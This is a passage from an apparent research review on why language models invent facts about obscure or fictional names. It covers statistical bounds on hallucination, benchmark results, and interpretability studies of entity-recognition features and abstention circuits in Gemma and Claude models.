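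Their analysis also gives no statistical reason for models to invent books and articles. Even a paper that nobody cites tends to appear on its author's CV and in several indexes, so few publications would appear only once in the training text. Models do invent them, so something else must contribute. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity, because the weights have to store much besides titles. If so, a real book could appear several times in the training text and still not be stored well enough for the model to recognise it.

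Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the prediction in simulations where they controlled the training data. The rate of false statements rose roughly linearly with the share of facts seen once. When they gave extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6 per cent of the total, false statements fell by half in some cases and miscalibration rose. The formula predicts this trade-off, though such simulations leave out most of what distinguishes a large language model from a simple one.

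### Judging statements and producing them

The same bound follows from a more general argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025). They compare producing a statement with deciding whether a statement is valid. The second task, which they call Is-It-Valid, resembles an existence question.

Half of the test statements are valid ones, drawn in proportion to how often they occur in the training source. The other half are errors, drawn at random from all the plausible ones. To turn a language model into a judge, the researchers set a threshold on the probability that it gives to each statement. If there are |E| possible errors, the judge accepts a statement when its probability is above 1/|E|. In the version without prompts, the inequality is:

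err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is wrong, err_iiv is the share of test statements the model misjudges, and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration at one point, as the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and their share of the training source. The inequality holds for any model, as long as the training source contains no errors.

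To prove this, suppose the judge wrongly accepts a share s of the errors. The model gives each of these errors a probability above 1/|E|, so their total probability is above s. Suppose the judge also wrongly rejects valid statements that make up a share t of the source. If δ is zero, the model gives a total probability of t to everything the judge rejects. At most |V| of the rejected statements are valid, and none has a probability above 1/|E|, so together the valid ones account for at most |V|/|E| of t. The rest goes to errors. The model's error rate is therefore at least s + t − |V|/|E|. Half the test statements are valid and half are errors, so err_iiv is the average of s and t, and the error rate is at least 2 err_iiv − |V|/|E|.

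With prompts, such as questions about a particular person's birthday, the inequality is the same except that |V| becomes the largest number of valid replies to any one prompt and |E| the smallest number of errors. For example, suppose that users ask a model about 100 people equally often. It learned 70 of the birthdays and never saw the other 30, so for those 30 people it spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates:

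- For each of the 30 people, the correct date has a probability of 1/365, which is just below the threshold of 1/364. The judge rejects it.
- The judge makes no other mistakes, so it misjudges 30 per cent of the valid statements and none of the errors. err_iiv is 0.15.
- There are two valid replies to each question, the right date and "I don't know", so the middle term is 2/364, or about 0.005. The model is calibrated at the threshold, so δ is 0.
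- The model must therefore give wrong dates at least 0.30 − 0.005, or 29.5 per cent, of the time. It actually gives them 29.9 per cent of the time.

If the model instead replies "I don't know" about the 30 people, it no longer makes any errors. The judge still rejects the 30 correct dates, so err_iiv is still 0.15. But the model now gives all of its probability to replies that the judge accepts, and those replies make up only 70 per cent of the training source, so δ is 0.30. The right side of the inequality falls just below zero, so the inequality no longer requires the model to make any errors.

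So the theorem does not make falsehoods inevitable. It applies to models that abstain, but a model that abstains more often than its training text has a larger δ. Kalai and colleagues explain why pretraining, the initial training on a large body of text, keeps δ small. If the model gave too much or too little total probability to the statements above the threshold, scaling those probabilities down or up would improve its predictions, and training tends to make such improvements. Later training has other objectives and can make the model abstain more, although common ways of grading models discourage this.

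They also prove a version for arbitrary facts that works for birthdays. It replaces err_iiv with the singleton rate, which is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples, N:

err ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Kalai and colleagues summarise this by saying that if 20 per cent of birthday facts appear once in the training data, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. This approximation is good only for large amounts of data. With δ at zero, the formula gives a minimum error rate of 8 per cent for a million examples and 18 per cent for 100 million. They also show that a calibrated model can keep its error rate close to the singleton rate, so the estimate is nearly exact for facts of this kind.

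These results have less bearing on existence questions than they may seem to. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so |V|/|E| is at least 1 and the main inequality holds trivially. Kalai and colleagues have a separate bound for multiple-choice questions with exactly one right answer and no option to abstain. With two choices, it means little more than that a model can't be right more often than the best possible judge of its type.

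A question about an invented name also violates the theorem's assumption that users ask the same kinds of questions that the training data answers. The theory explains why a model has little information about obscure real things and why pretraining does not teach it to stay silent about them. Experiments are needed to measure how often it will accept an invented name.

### Probability given to unread statements

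Even if a model can avoid errors by becoming less calibrated, not every loss of calibration will work, as Das and Srivastava (2026) show in *Innovation*. They define a model's innovation rate as the total probability it gives to statements that are not in its training data. In Kalai and Vempala's framework, all the training statements are true, so a model that produces falsehoods must have an innovation rate above zero. Das and Srivastava prove that the reverse is almost always true.

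Their proof rests on two of Kalai and Vempala's assumptions: true statements are scarce, and all unread statements are equally likely to be true. A model that spreads its probability over many unread statements will mostly hit false ones. A model that concentrates it on one statement will almost certainly have picked a false one. If K is the largest possible number of true statements and |U| is the number of unread ones, then with probability at least 1 − c:

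false statements ≥ innovation rate × (1 − K/(c|U|))

c can be anything between K/|U| and 1. For example, if there are at most 1,000 true statements and a million unread statements, a model with an innovation rate of 10 per cent has a 95 per cent chance of producing falsehoods at a rate of at least 9.8 per cent. The formula includes neither miscalibration nor the size of the training set. More data helps only if it leads the model to give less probability to statements it hasn't read.

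Das and Srivastava tried this on n-gram models, which choose each word by counting which words followed the previous few in the training text. They trained the models on 2,350 short customer reviews, then had a human and four language models judge whether each generated text could be a review. The share of texts that failed closely followed the share that was not in the training data. This is weak evidence about plausible falsehoods, because the judges were testing whether the text made sense, and simple n-gram models often write nonsense.

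For names, the weakest part of the theory is the assumption that unread statements are equally likely to be true. Even to someone who has never heard of it, *Computational Methods in Systems Biology* is a more likely conference title than a random string of words. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, drop the assumption for a group of plausible candidates to study how models make scientific discoveries. If each candidate has a 10 to 25 per cent chance of being true, a model that proposes them will produce one truth for every three to nine falsehoods. The researchers trained models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences, and the models made more discoveries when more of their training facts appeared only once.

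A model that judges an unfamiliar name by how plausible it sounds will accept some real things it never read about, along with invented things whose names sound similar.

### Knowing more and guessing less

Two 2023 studies, one by Kandpal and colleagues and one that introduced a test called PopQA, found that models were less accurate about rarer facts and entities. Current models know far more, so it is more useful to ask what they do at the limit of their knowledge.

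The testing company Artificial Analysis, in its *Intelligence Benchmarking* methodology, describes the current version of AA-Omniscience as 3,000 questions that models answer in their own words. It reports accuracy separately from the hallucination rate, which its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page defines as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined or answered only partly. This rate is not comparable with PhantomBench's hallucination rate, which is a share of all responses.

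The table's share of all questions answered wrongly is calculated from the published figures. Version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores.

| Model | Version | Correct | Wrong | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1 | 54% | about 41% | 88% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 65.4% | 22.0% | 63.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 | 67.2% | 23.8% | 72.6% |
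| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1.1 | 79% | about 12% | about 57% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | at least 45% | at most 2.3% | 4.2% |

The figures for Gemini 3 Pro Preview come from *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. When the benchmark began in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the leading models gave slightly more correct answers than wrong ones. Fable 5.2 now gives more than six times as many correct answers as wrong ones on harder questions.

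This came mostly from knowing more. When Fable 5.2 doesn't get a question right, it still gives a wrong answer more than half the time. Accuracy and guessing can rise together, as they did from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4 per cent of the questions. Its correct and wrong answers each rose by 1.8 percentage points, so its net score didn't change.

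Gemini 4 Carbon gives fewer correct answers, but it rarely gives a wrong one. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that its hallucination rate is the lowest of any model that answers at least 45 per cent of the questions correctly. Its net score is below the top three, so its accuracy is at most about 66 per cent. It therefore declines or only partly answers at least 32 per cent of the questions, compared with about 9 per cent for Fable 5.2.

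A strict threshold for answering can also produce a low hallucination rate. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, at 8 per cent. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that accuracy correlates strongly with size among open-weight models, so a model this small probably knows few of the answers and declines most of the questions. Carbon's result is more impressive because Carbon also answers many questions correctly.

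These results fit the theory, which limits how well a model can do only if the model abstains at about the rate found in its training text. But Artificial Analysis does not sort the questions by how often each fact appears in training text, so the figures do not show how the models do on the rarest facts.

### Real people who score like fictional ones

The NameRank project compares real and fictional entities directly. In *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, Li and Shi (2026) gave 36 models the names of 4,685 real people, works, organisations and other entities, each with a short description such as a job and a field. They asked each model what it knew about each entity and told it to reply "unknown" if it did not recognise the name.

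Another model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, judged the responses against a reference answer. A response counted as recognition only if it gave a specific, correct fact that a reader could not have guessed from the description. Both "unknown" and an invented biography scored zero. An entity's score is the share of the 36 models that recognised it, so a score of 0.12 means that about four models did.

Li and Shi also made up researchers, founders, medallists and papers, and put them through the same procedure.

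| Group | Average score |
|---|---|
| Named machine-learning methods | 0.92 |
| Working researchers | 0.40 |
| International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallists | 0.12 |
| People listed as authors of the GPT-5 system card | 0.09 |
| China's 2009 informatics olympiad: gold medallists | 0.10 |
| The same olympiad: silver medallists | 0.03 |
| The same olympiad: bronze medallists | 0.02 |
| Fictional papers | 0.06 |
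| Fictional people and artifacts | 0.02 or less |

The bronze medallists are real people who did well in a national competition, but models recall roughly as much about them as about people who don't exist. Fictional papers score higher because a model can correctly guess a paper's subject from a descriptive title. A real paper's score of 0.06 might therefore come entirely from guesses based on its title.

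The scores seem to follow how much text contains a name, which is not the same as how important or widely used the thing is. A website that tracked US visa appointments had close to a million users at its peak but scored only 0.39, below software tools with far smaller audiences. Li and Shi suggest that its users told one another what the site did without naming it. When they compared researchers with similar citation counts, those at MIT and Berkeley still scored higher than those at two other Californian campuses.

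News events allow a more direct test, because Wikipedia records daily views for each article. Across 258 events from 2021 to 2023, the peak level of attention explained 34 per cent of the variation in scores, and how long the attention lasted added only 4.5 percentage points. This is consistent with most of the text about an event appearing while interest is highest, although page views measure reading, not writing.

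Timing could have explained some of the low scores, since a model can't recall people who became known after its training cutoff. To check, Li and Shi compared models trained before and after two groups of authors appeared in print. The later models improved on the more recent authors, but by less than they improved on a stable comparison group. Appearing in print before a model was trained was not enough for the model to recall anything about these authors.

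NameRank cannot measure how often models accept fictional people as real. The judge gives no credit for invented facts, so a fictional researcher would score near zero whether every model replied "unknown" or every model wrote a false biography. The score also may not distinguish a model that has seen a bronze medallist's name only in a list of results from one that has never seen the name.

Li and Shi also asked models which of two entities they recognised better, and combined the choices into a ranking that agreed well with the NameRank scores (rank correlation 0.83). But each model's ranking correlated with how widely the other models recognised a name (about 0.6), and hardly at all with the model's own record on the entities it had shown it knew. When a pair contained a fictional name and one the model knew, the model almost never chose the fictional one, but these pairs were easy, such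 as Jane Austen and Rhaela Durcett.

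## How does a model recognise a name?

A model that picks Jane Austen over Rhaela Durcett must process the two names differently. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for this difference in small open-weight models from Google and Meta. They found SAE latents that fire mostly on names the model can recall facts about, and others that fire mostly on names it can't. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how similar components lead Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's commercial model, to answer a question or abstain.

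### How a model retrieves a fact

Each transformer layer has a set of attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). The attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. Each head gives every earlier token a score that determines how much it copies from that token. The MLP works on each token separately.

Suppose a model has to complete "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". It gets to the answer in roughly three steps:

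1. Attention heads in the early layers gather the whole name at its last token. The word "Men" appears in thousands of titles, so the model can't identify the film until the residual stream at "Men" also contains "12" and "Angry".
2. MLPs in the early layers add information that the weights associate with the whole name.
3. Attention heads in later layers, working at the end of the prompt, pick out the relevant fact from "Men" and copy it to the final token, where the model predicts the next word.

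Earlier researchers had worked out this pathway in other models. Ferrando and colleagues used activation patching to find the same arrangement of attention heads in Google's Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They ran the model on a prompt about a player it knew, such as LeBron James, and saved the activity at one point in the network. Then they ran it on a prompt about an unknown player and replaced the activity at that point with the saved activity. If the prediction moved from, say, "Warriors" towards "Lakers", that point carried information about which player the prompt named.

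They also looked at which words individual heads made more likely. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, one head in Gemma 2 2B promoted "Clippers" and "Raptors", and another promoted "NBA" and "basketball". For the German town of Detmold, the same two heads promoted "Westfalen" and "German". The extraction is imprecise, since the first head also promoted "Niagara" for Leonard and "Volkswagen" for Detmold.

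By the middle layers, the last token of a name holds the assembled name and whatever the model has retrieved about it. Ferrando and colleagues looked for signs of recognition there.

### Known and unknown names

The models had to complete sentences about 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs, whose names came from Wikidata, a free database of facts. For example, the sentences about players covered birthplace, birth date and teams, and those about songs covered artist, album, year and genre.

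The researchers labelled a name "known" for a model if the model got at least two facts about it right, and "unknown" if it got everything wrong. They discarded names with exactly one right answer. They used half of the names to find the latents, a tenth to choose settings and the rest for testing.

All of these players, films, cities and songs are real, so "unknown" means only that the model failed to recall the facts. The name may still have appeared in its training data. A name can also be wrongly labelled "known" when the model guesses correctly, for example that a town with a German name is in Germany or that a song is pop. Ferrando and colleagues accept some errors of this kind because they only needed the two groups to differ clearly on average.

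### Choosing the latents

Google has published sparse autoencoders for every layer of the Gemma 2 models. Their latents are exactly zero unless they exceed a threshold, so at any token each latent either fires or doesn't. The researchers recorded which latents fired at the last token of each name, and gave each latent a separation score:

separation score = share of known names on which it fires − share of unknown names on which it fires

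If a latent fires on 80 of 100 known players and 10 of 100 unknown ones, its score is 0.80 − 0.10, or 0.70. A score of 1 would mean it fires on every known name and no unknown one. To find latents for unknown names, the researchers reversed the subtraction.

A latent could score well on players because it responds to basketball stars, and be useless for cities. To avoid this, Ferrando and colleagues took each latent's lowest score across the four types and chose the latent whose lowest score was highest. The two latents in this made-up example have the same average score, but the method picks B:

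| Latent | Players | Films | Cities | Songs | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.50 |

They also excluded any latent that fired on more than 2 per cent of tokens in random text, because such a latent would not be specific to names.

In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, the best scores rose through the early layers, peaked around layer 9 and then levelled off. The latents that worked for all four types were also mostly in the middle layers. This fits the retrieval pathway, since the model can hardly recognise a name before putting it together.

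The chosen known-entity latent fires on LeBron James, San Francisco and *12 Angry Men*. The unknown-entity latent fires on Wilson Brown, a made-up player, and on altered versions of famous names, such as "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and, for the Beatles song, "Turquoise Submarine". In these examples at least, having mostly familiar parts was not enough for a name to register as known.

When the best latents are picked from many thousands, their scores on the names used to pick them will tend to be inflated, so their performance on new names matters. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.87 for the known-entity latent and 0.75 for the unknown-entity latent on 800 names from the test set. Both latents are informative, but neither could reliably classify individual names.

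### Two checks on what the latents respond to

Ferrando and colleagues tested the latents on 283 songs released after the models' training cutoffs. These songs are real, but they should not have been in the models' training data. The table shows how often each latent fired.

| Model | Songs that set off the "unknown" latent | Songs that set off the "known" latent |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76% | 13% |
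| Gemma 2 9B | 55% | 22% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 53% | 6% |

The unknown-entity latent fired more often in all three models, as expected if the latents track what the model learned. But it didn't fire on a quarter to a half of the songs, so its not firing is poor evidence that a model has learned a name. Some of the titles may also have appeared in the training text, perhaps because an older song has the same title. All of these songs are real, so the latent's firing can't show that something doesn't exist.

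The other check tested a simpler explanation, that the latents might respond to how predictable a token is rather than to knowledge of the entity. This was plausible because the words of a famous title are easier to predict from one another than those of an obscure one. Ferrando and colleagues measured the correlation between each latent's activity and the probability the model assigned to the token, over a large sample of web text. The largest correlation in any of the three models was 0.067, and they concluded that predictability does not explain the latents.

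This test is weaker than it looks for the known-entity latent, which fires on only 0.6 per cent of tokens in Gemma 2 2B. A latent that fires so rarely can hardly correlate strongly with a quantity that varies across all tokens. Even if the tokens it fired on were a full standard deviation more predictable than average, the correlation would be only about 0.08, not far above the observed 0.067. The test is more convincing for the unknown-entity latent. If that latent responded to surprising tokens, its correlation with predictability would be negative, but it was not measurably below zero in any of the three models.

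### Changing the latents

To test whether the latents affect answers, the researchers used the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. A base model only continues text. Google had trained the chat version further to answer questions, with some examples that encourage it to decline when it lacks the information.

They steered the model by adding each latent's direction to the residual stream, from the last token of the name to the end of the prompt. The added vector was about twice as long as the residual stream vector, which is a very large change. They asked the steered model 100 questions about unknown entities and counted abstentions by searching for phrases models typically use when they decline to answer.

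Without steering, the model abstained on some of the questions. Turning up the unknown-entity latent made it abstain on almost all of them, for all four types of entity. The same steering also made it decline to answer a question about a well-known basketball player. Turning up the known-entity latent reduced abstention only slightly. In one case, though, it made the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown, who does not exist, when the unsteered model had declined to answer.

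In one set of replies, the effect changed with the strength of the steering. Asked where the basketball player Leo Barnhorst was born, the unsteered model wrongly answered Berlin. At a strength of 200 it replied that it had no access to real-time information, and at 400 that it could find nothing about a player of that name. At 500 it called him a professional soccer player, and at 800 it began to call him Leo Barnhart. The researchers used strengths between 400 and 550, so their range included at least one at which the model made something up instead of declining to answer.

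They also tested the reverse, by removing the unknown-entity direction from the model's weights. Each layer writes to the residual stream by multiplying its results by a matrix of weights, W. If d is the latent's direction, written as a row of numbers and scaled to length 1, the new matrix is:

W_new = W − W dᵀd

The subtracted part is whatever the matrix would have written along d. After this change to every such matrix, no part of the model can write in that direction, and the model abstained far less often. This evidence is useful because it doesn't depend on an unnaturally large push. But the edit removes the direction at every token and layer, along with anything else the model uses it for, so the drop in abstention may not come only from losing the response to unknown names.

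The results in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B were similar but weaker. In Llama, turning up the known-entity latent did not reduce abstention. Che and Li repeated the steering in Gemma 2 2B and raised abstention from 33 to 79 per cent, but found almost no effect when they kept the unknown-entity latent within its normal range.

The sparse autoencoders were trained on the base model, before Google trained the chat version to abstain. If the latents do influence when the chat version abstains, that training probably linked abstaining to a distinction the base model already made. The distinction is useful in a base model too, because the best way to continue a sentence about a famous person depends on facts about them.

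### Less attention to unfamiliar names

The latents also affect retrieval. Ferrando and colleagues found that the fact-fetching heads attended more to the last token of a known name than to that of an unknown one. Turning up the unknown-entity latent on a known name reduced this attention, and turning up the known-entity latent on an unknown name increased it.

They compared these changes with the effect of ten randomly chosen latents at the same strength. The table shows how many of the ten comparisons were statistically significant in the expected direction.

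| Model | Known-entity latent raises attention | Unknown-entity latent lowers attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The exception is the top unknown-entity latent in Gemma 2 9B, but the second-best latent in that model passed nine of the ten comparisons. The researchers used a much smaller push in these tests than for abstention, with a strength of 100 in the Gemma models.

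A mistaken "unknown" signal could therefore make the model abstain and also keep the later heads from fetching a fact that the weights contain. A mistaken "known" signal would direct those heads to a name with nothing useful attached to it.

### Asking the model whether it knows a name

Ferrando and colleagues also asked the model directly, "Are you sure you know the movie *12 Angry Men*? Answer yes or no", and did the same for the other names. They compared the model's scores for "Yes" and "No" as the next word. A model converts these scores, called logits, into probabilities.

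Gemma 2 2B favoured "Yes" even for unknown names. Turning up the unknown-entity latent on known names reduced the lead of "Yes", and turning up the known-entity latent on unknown names slightly increased it. Gemma 2 9B behaved similarly.

The model contained latents that distinguished the two groups of names, and these had some influence on its replies, but not enough to overcome its bias towards answering "Yes". In signal detection terms, its threshold for saying "Yes" was loose. A user who read only the replies would conclude that the model couldn't tell the names apart.

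Asking a model whether it is sure it knows a person is similar to asking whether that person exists, but the right answers can differ. If the model can't place an obscure but real footballer, the honest answer to "Are you sure you know him?" is "no", even though he exists.

### A latent for doubtful answers

A model can recognise a name without knowing the fact a user wants. Ferrando and colleagues therefore looked for latents that predict whether an answer will be wrong. They used the chat version of Gemma 2B, an older model than Gemma 2 2B. They read the residual stream just before the model began its answer, when it had processed the whole question and not only the name.

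They left out the questions the model declined to answer, which removed nearly all the questions about players, and compared the remaining right and wrong answers. For each latent they calculated a t-statistic, the difference between its average activity before right and wrong answers divided by the uncertainty in that difference. They again chose the latent whose lowest score across entity types was highest.

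On new questions, this latent tended to be more active before wrong answers (AUROC 0.732). That is well above chance, but a developer who used the latent alone to decide when the model should abstain would miss many errors or get many false alarms.

In ordinary text, the latent is most active where a writer lacks information, as in reports that the cause of a fire is still under investigation or that a patient's condition "was not disclosed". It may have developed to represent missing information in the text the model reads. The results suggest it also becomes active when the model itself lacks information, though they don't establish that it affects the answer.

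### Abstention as the default in Claude

Lindsey and colleagues studied a larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a second network to imitate its MLPs using 30 million components, which they call features. As with SAE latents, only a few features are active at a time, and many have a recognisable meaning. Because the second network imitates what the MLPs compute, the researchers could also estimate how much each feature contributed to later features and to the next word. They drew these contributions as a graph, then tested it by changing features in the original model.

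The method gave the researchers satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from those successes.

One of these examples was Michael Batkin, which is not the name of any well-known sportsman. Given the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" to continue, the model wrote "Pickleball". This is reasonable for a program that predicts text, because a sentence that begins like this nearly always ends with a sport. When a user asked the same thing in a conversation, the model apologised and replied that it could not find a definitive record of such a person.

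The graph for the apology had two competing parts. Features related to sport pushed the model to name one. A group of "can't answer" features pushed it to apologise, and these won. Their input came from two places:

- Features that are active in any conversation between a user and the assistant. The "can't answer" features therefore seem to be on by default, whatever the question.
- A group of "unknown name" features. The separate tokens of "Michael Batkin" activated these, as did a feature for first names in general, so they too seem to be on by default whenever a name appears.

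When the user asked about Michael Jordan instead, features specific to Jordan activated a group of "known entity" and "known answer" features. These inhibited the "can't answer" features, and the model replied "Basketball".

With this circuit, the model abstains unless it recognises the name, so it doesn't have to detect that a name is unfamiliar. This would be a sensible arrangement for a model to learn, because training can only teach it to respond to names in the training data, and the number of other names is unlimited.

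The researchers tested this account by changing the features. When they turned up the "known answer" features in the Batkin question, the model named an apparently random sport, such as chess. When they turned the same features down in the Jordan question, it sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

Other results fitted less well. Turning up the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline to answer about Jordan. Ferrando and colleagues, by contrast, had made Gemma decline to answer about a famous player by turning up a single latent. The changes also had to be large compared with the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues infer that they found only part of the mechanism.

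### When a familiar name switches off the default

The same circuit may explain some falsehoods. Lindsey and colleagues asked the model to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. Karpathy and the paper are both real, and the model invented only the connection between them.

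When the researchers asked the model for a paper by Josh Batson, one of the study's authors, it replied that he might be a researcher but that it could not confidently name a paper of his. The "can't answer" features were active and the "known answer" features were not. When the researchers increased the activity of the "known answer" features, the model made something up.

For Karpathy, several of the "known entity" and "known answer" features from the Jordan question were active, though more weakly. They inhibited the "can't answer" features even though the model could not recall a paper. When the researchers turned these features down far enough, the "can't answer" features became more active and the model declined to answer.

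According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, such misfires occur when Claude recognises a name but has no other information about the person. The Karpathy example doesn't quite fit that description. Lindsey and colleagues think the model chose a deep-learning paper because it had learned that Karpathy works on deep learning. It had learned a good deal about him, but not the fact the user wanted. The features responded to the person, while the question required a signal about one particular fact, more like the uncertainty latent in Gemma.

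If a user asked whether there is a researcher called Andrej Karpathy, the features that misfired would support the right answer. Recognising a name is good evidence that the thing exists, at least outside fiction, but much weaker evidence that the model can answer further questions about it. A model with this circuit could do well on existence questions and still give false facts about the real people it recognises.

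A model could also make the opposite mistake and recognise a name that refers to nothing. In the Batkin example, a common first name alone did not cause this. The example doesn't show whether names like *Methods in Intelligent Human*, which contain longer pieces of real names, would cause it.

### The same question in other models

Anthropic has not released Claude's weights, so outside researchers can't repeat this study on the same model. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the internals of language models, reports that several groups have rebuilt the tracing method for small open-weight models such as Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-4B. Other researchers have tested parts of the study's explanation with simpler tools.

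Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, steered Gemma-4-12B along a direction for familiarity at a single layer. The model is newer and larger than those Ferrando and colleagues used. Steering towards unfamiliarity raised the abstention rate on questions about well-known Polish entities from 24 to 100 per cent. On questions about unknown ones, steering towards familiarity lowered the rate from 73 per cent to zero. The direction thus worked both ways, whereas the known-entity latent in Gemma 2 2B had only a slight effect.

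Many different directions can separate real names from invented ones, and not all of them make the model abstain. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) perfectly separated questions about invented places such as "Norlandia" from questions about real ones in Gemma 2 2B. But when they pushed the model along a direction that separated them, it abstained less and invented more. They also found an SAE latent that fired on 88 per cent of the invented names and none of the real ones, but turning it up to 50 times its normal strength did not change how often the model abstained.

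Not all models abstain by default. In Brzezinka's study of twelve models, only Gemma-4-12B abstained without steering. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) put 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema to Qwen3-1.7B. Some were about obscure facts, such as who won the Best Actor award at the 1968 Oscars, and others were about events after the training cutoff. The model abstained 147 times, always on questions about events after the cutoff, and nearly all of those questions mentioned a year. It never abstained on the 296 questions about earlier events, though it answered 156 of them wrongly.

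The abstentions almost always began with "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023". Kazei found an SAE latent that produces this opening. Turning it up changed the first word of all 30 wrong answers in a test, but only about a third of the new replies were abstentions. In the rest, the model opened cautiously and then answered anyway. A search through all 32,768 latents found none that marked wrong answers in general.

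Kazei concludes that Qwen3-1.7B works the opposite way from Claude 3.5 Haiku. It answers by default and abstains only when something, apparently a recent date, prompts it to. The model's behaviour is stronger evidence for this than the search of its internal activity, because the sparse autoencoder captured only about half of the variation in that activity and could have missed a relevant component.

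Llama 3.2 3B abstained on 475 of the 487 questions about later events that it failed to answer correctly, and Kazei groups it with Claude as a model that abstains by default. Llama's place in that group is less certain, because a model that had only learned to be cautious about recent years would produce the same result. Kazei suggests that whether a model abstains by default depends on how developers train it after pretraining. If so, two models could recognise the same names equally well, but one would abstain when it didn't recognise a name while the other made something up.

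## Does the internal signal measure memory or the look of a name?

A probe that separates real names from invented ones may be detecting differences in spelling, length or style rather than memory. Galeone and colleagues separated the two groups perfectly with their probes, but they describe all the invented names in that test as clearly non-existent. Their harder test includes "Karvistan", which sounds invented, and Vanuatu, a real country whose name might also sound invented to some people.

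Memory seems to explain most of the signal when researchers compare famous things with obscure ones. For existence questions, the more important comparison is between obscure real things and invented ones. The signal is much weaker in that comparison, and the look of the names could explain a good part of it.

### Controls for the look of a name

Researchers can test the objection in several ways:

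- Choose invented names with as many tokens as the real ones. Models tend to split rare names into more pieces, so length alone can give an invented name away.
- Use near misses, which change a famous name slightly, as "Roman Lewandowicz" does with the footballer Robert Lewandowski. A probe that relies on general style should score the two names alike. The altered name has to be spelled plausibly, or it will look like a typing error.
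- Include obscure real entities. If the signal comes from memory, they should score close to invented names. If it comes from the odd look of invented names, they should score close to famous ones.
- Test the probe on entities that were not in its training set, so that it can't succeed by memorising particular names.
- Change the wording of the question, in case the probe has learned something about the prompt.

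Matching invented names to real ones is hard, even when researchers try to do it. *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?* (2026), a study of models acting as survey respondents, paired real survey items with invented twins. The researchers compared the two groups on letter sequences, number of tokens and how predictable the text was, and discarded any twin that one of the tested models claimed to recognise. The number of tokens still separated the groups better than the researchers' target allowed. Discarding recognised twins made sense for that study, but in a test of false acceptance it would remove the names that fool models.

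### Two early probes

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained models to predict, before trying a question, whether they could answer it. They called the predicted probability P(IK), for "I know". A model first wrote 30 answers to each trivia question, with some randomness in its choice of words. If 20 were right, the training set included 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". The researchers then added an output to the model and trained the whole model to predict the label from the question.

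On new trivia questions, their largest model separated those it could usually answer from those it couldn't with an AUROC of 0.86. After training only on trivia, the model scored 0.93 on arithmetic but 0.61 on a story-completion task, and its probabilities were often badly calibrated on tasks other than trivia.

Kadavath and colleagues point out that a model could predict its own success well by learning how hard questions are in general, without learning anything about its own knowledge. To check, they compared two models of similar ability trained on different text. The models were somewhat better at predicting their own success than each other's, which general difficulty can't explain.

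P(IK) depends on the whole question. Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, tried to predict a model's accuracy from an entity's name alone. They gave the model the words "This document describes" followed by a name, such as Napoleon. They took the residual stream at the last token of the name, averaged it over three layers about three quarters of the way through the model, and trained this probe:

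predicted accuracy = σ(θ · z)

Here z is the averaged list of numbers, θ is a list of coefficients, and σ converts the total to a value between 0 and 1. The target was the share of questions about each entity that the model answered correctly, out of about five.

On entities that were not in the training set, the probe's predictions correlated with the actual accuracy of six models at 0.58 to 0.68, compared with 0.25 to 0.32 for Wikipedia page views. All of the entities were real, so the probe could not have relied on signs that a name was invented, but it could have learned which kinds of name the model does well on.

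Gottesman and Geva also trained a Llama 2 model on Wikipedia articles about some of the entities. The probe's scores for those entities rose, while its scores for other entities tended to fall. The spelling of the names stayed the same, so the change in scores must have come from what the model had learned.

### Famous, obscure and invented Polish names

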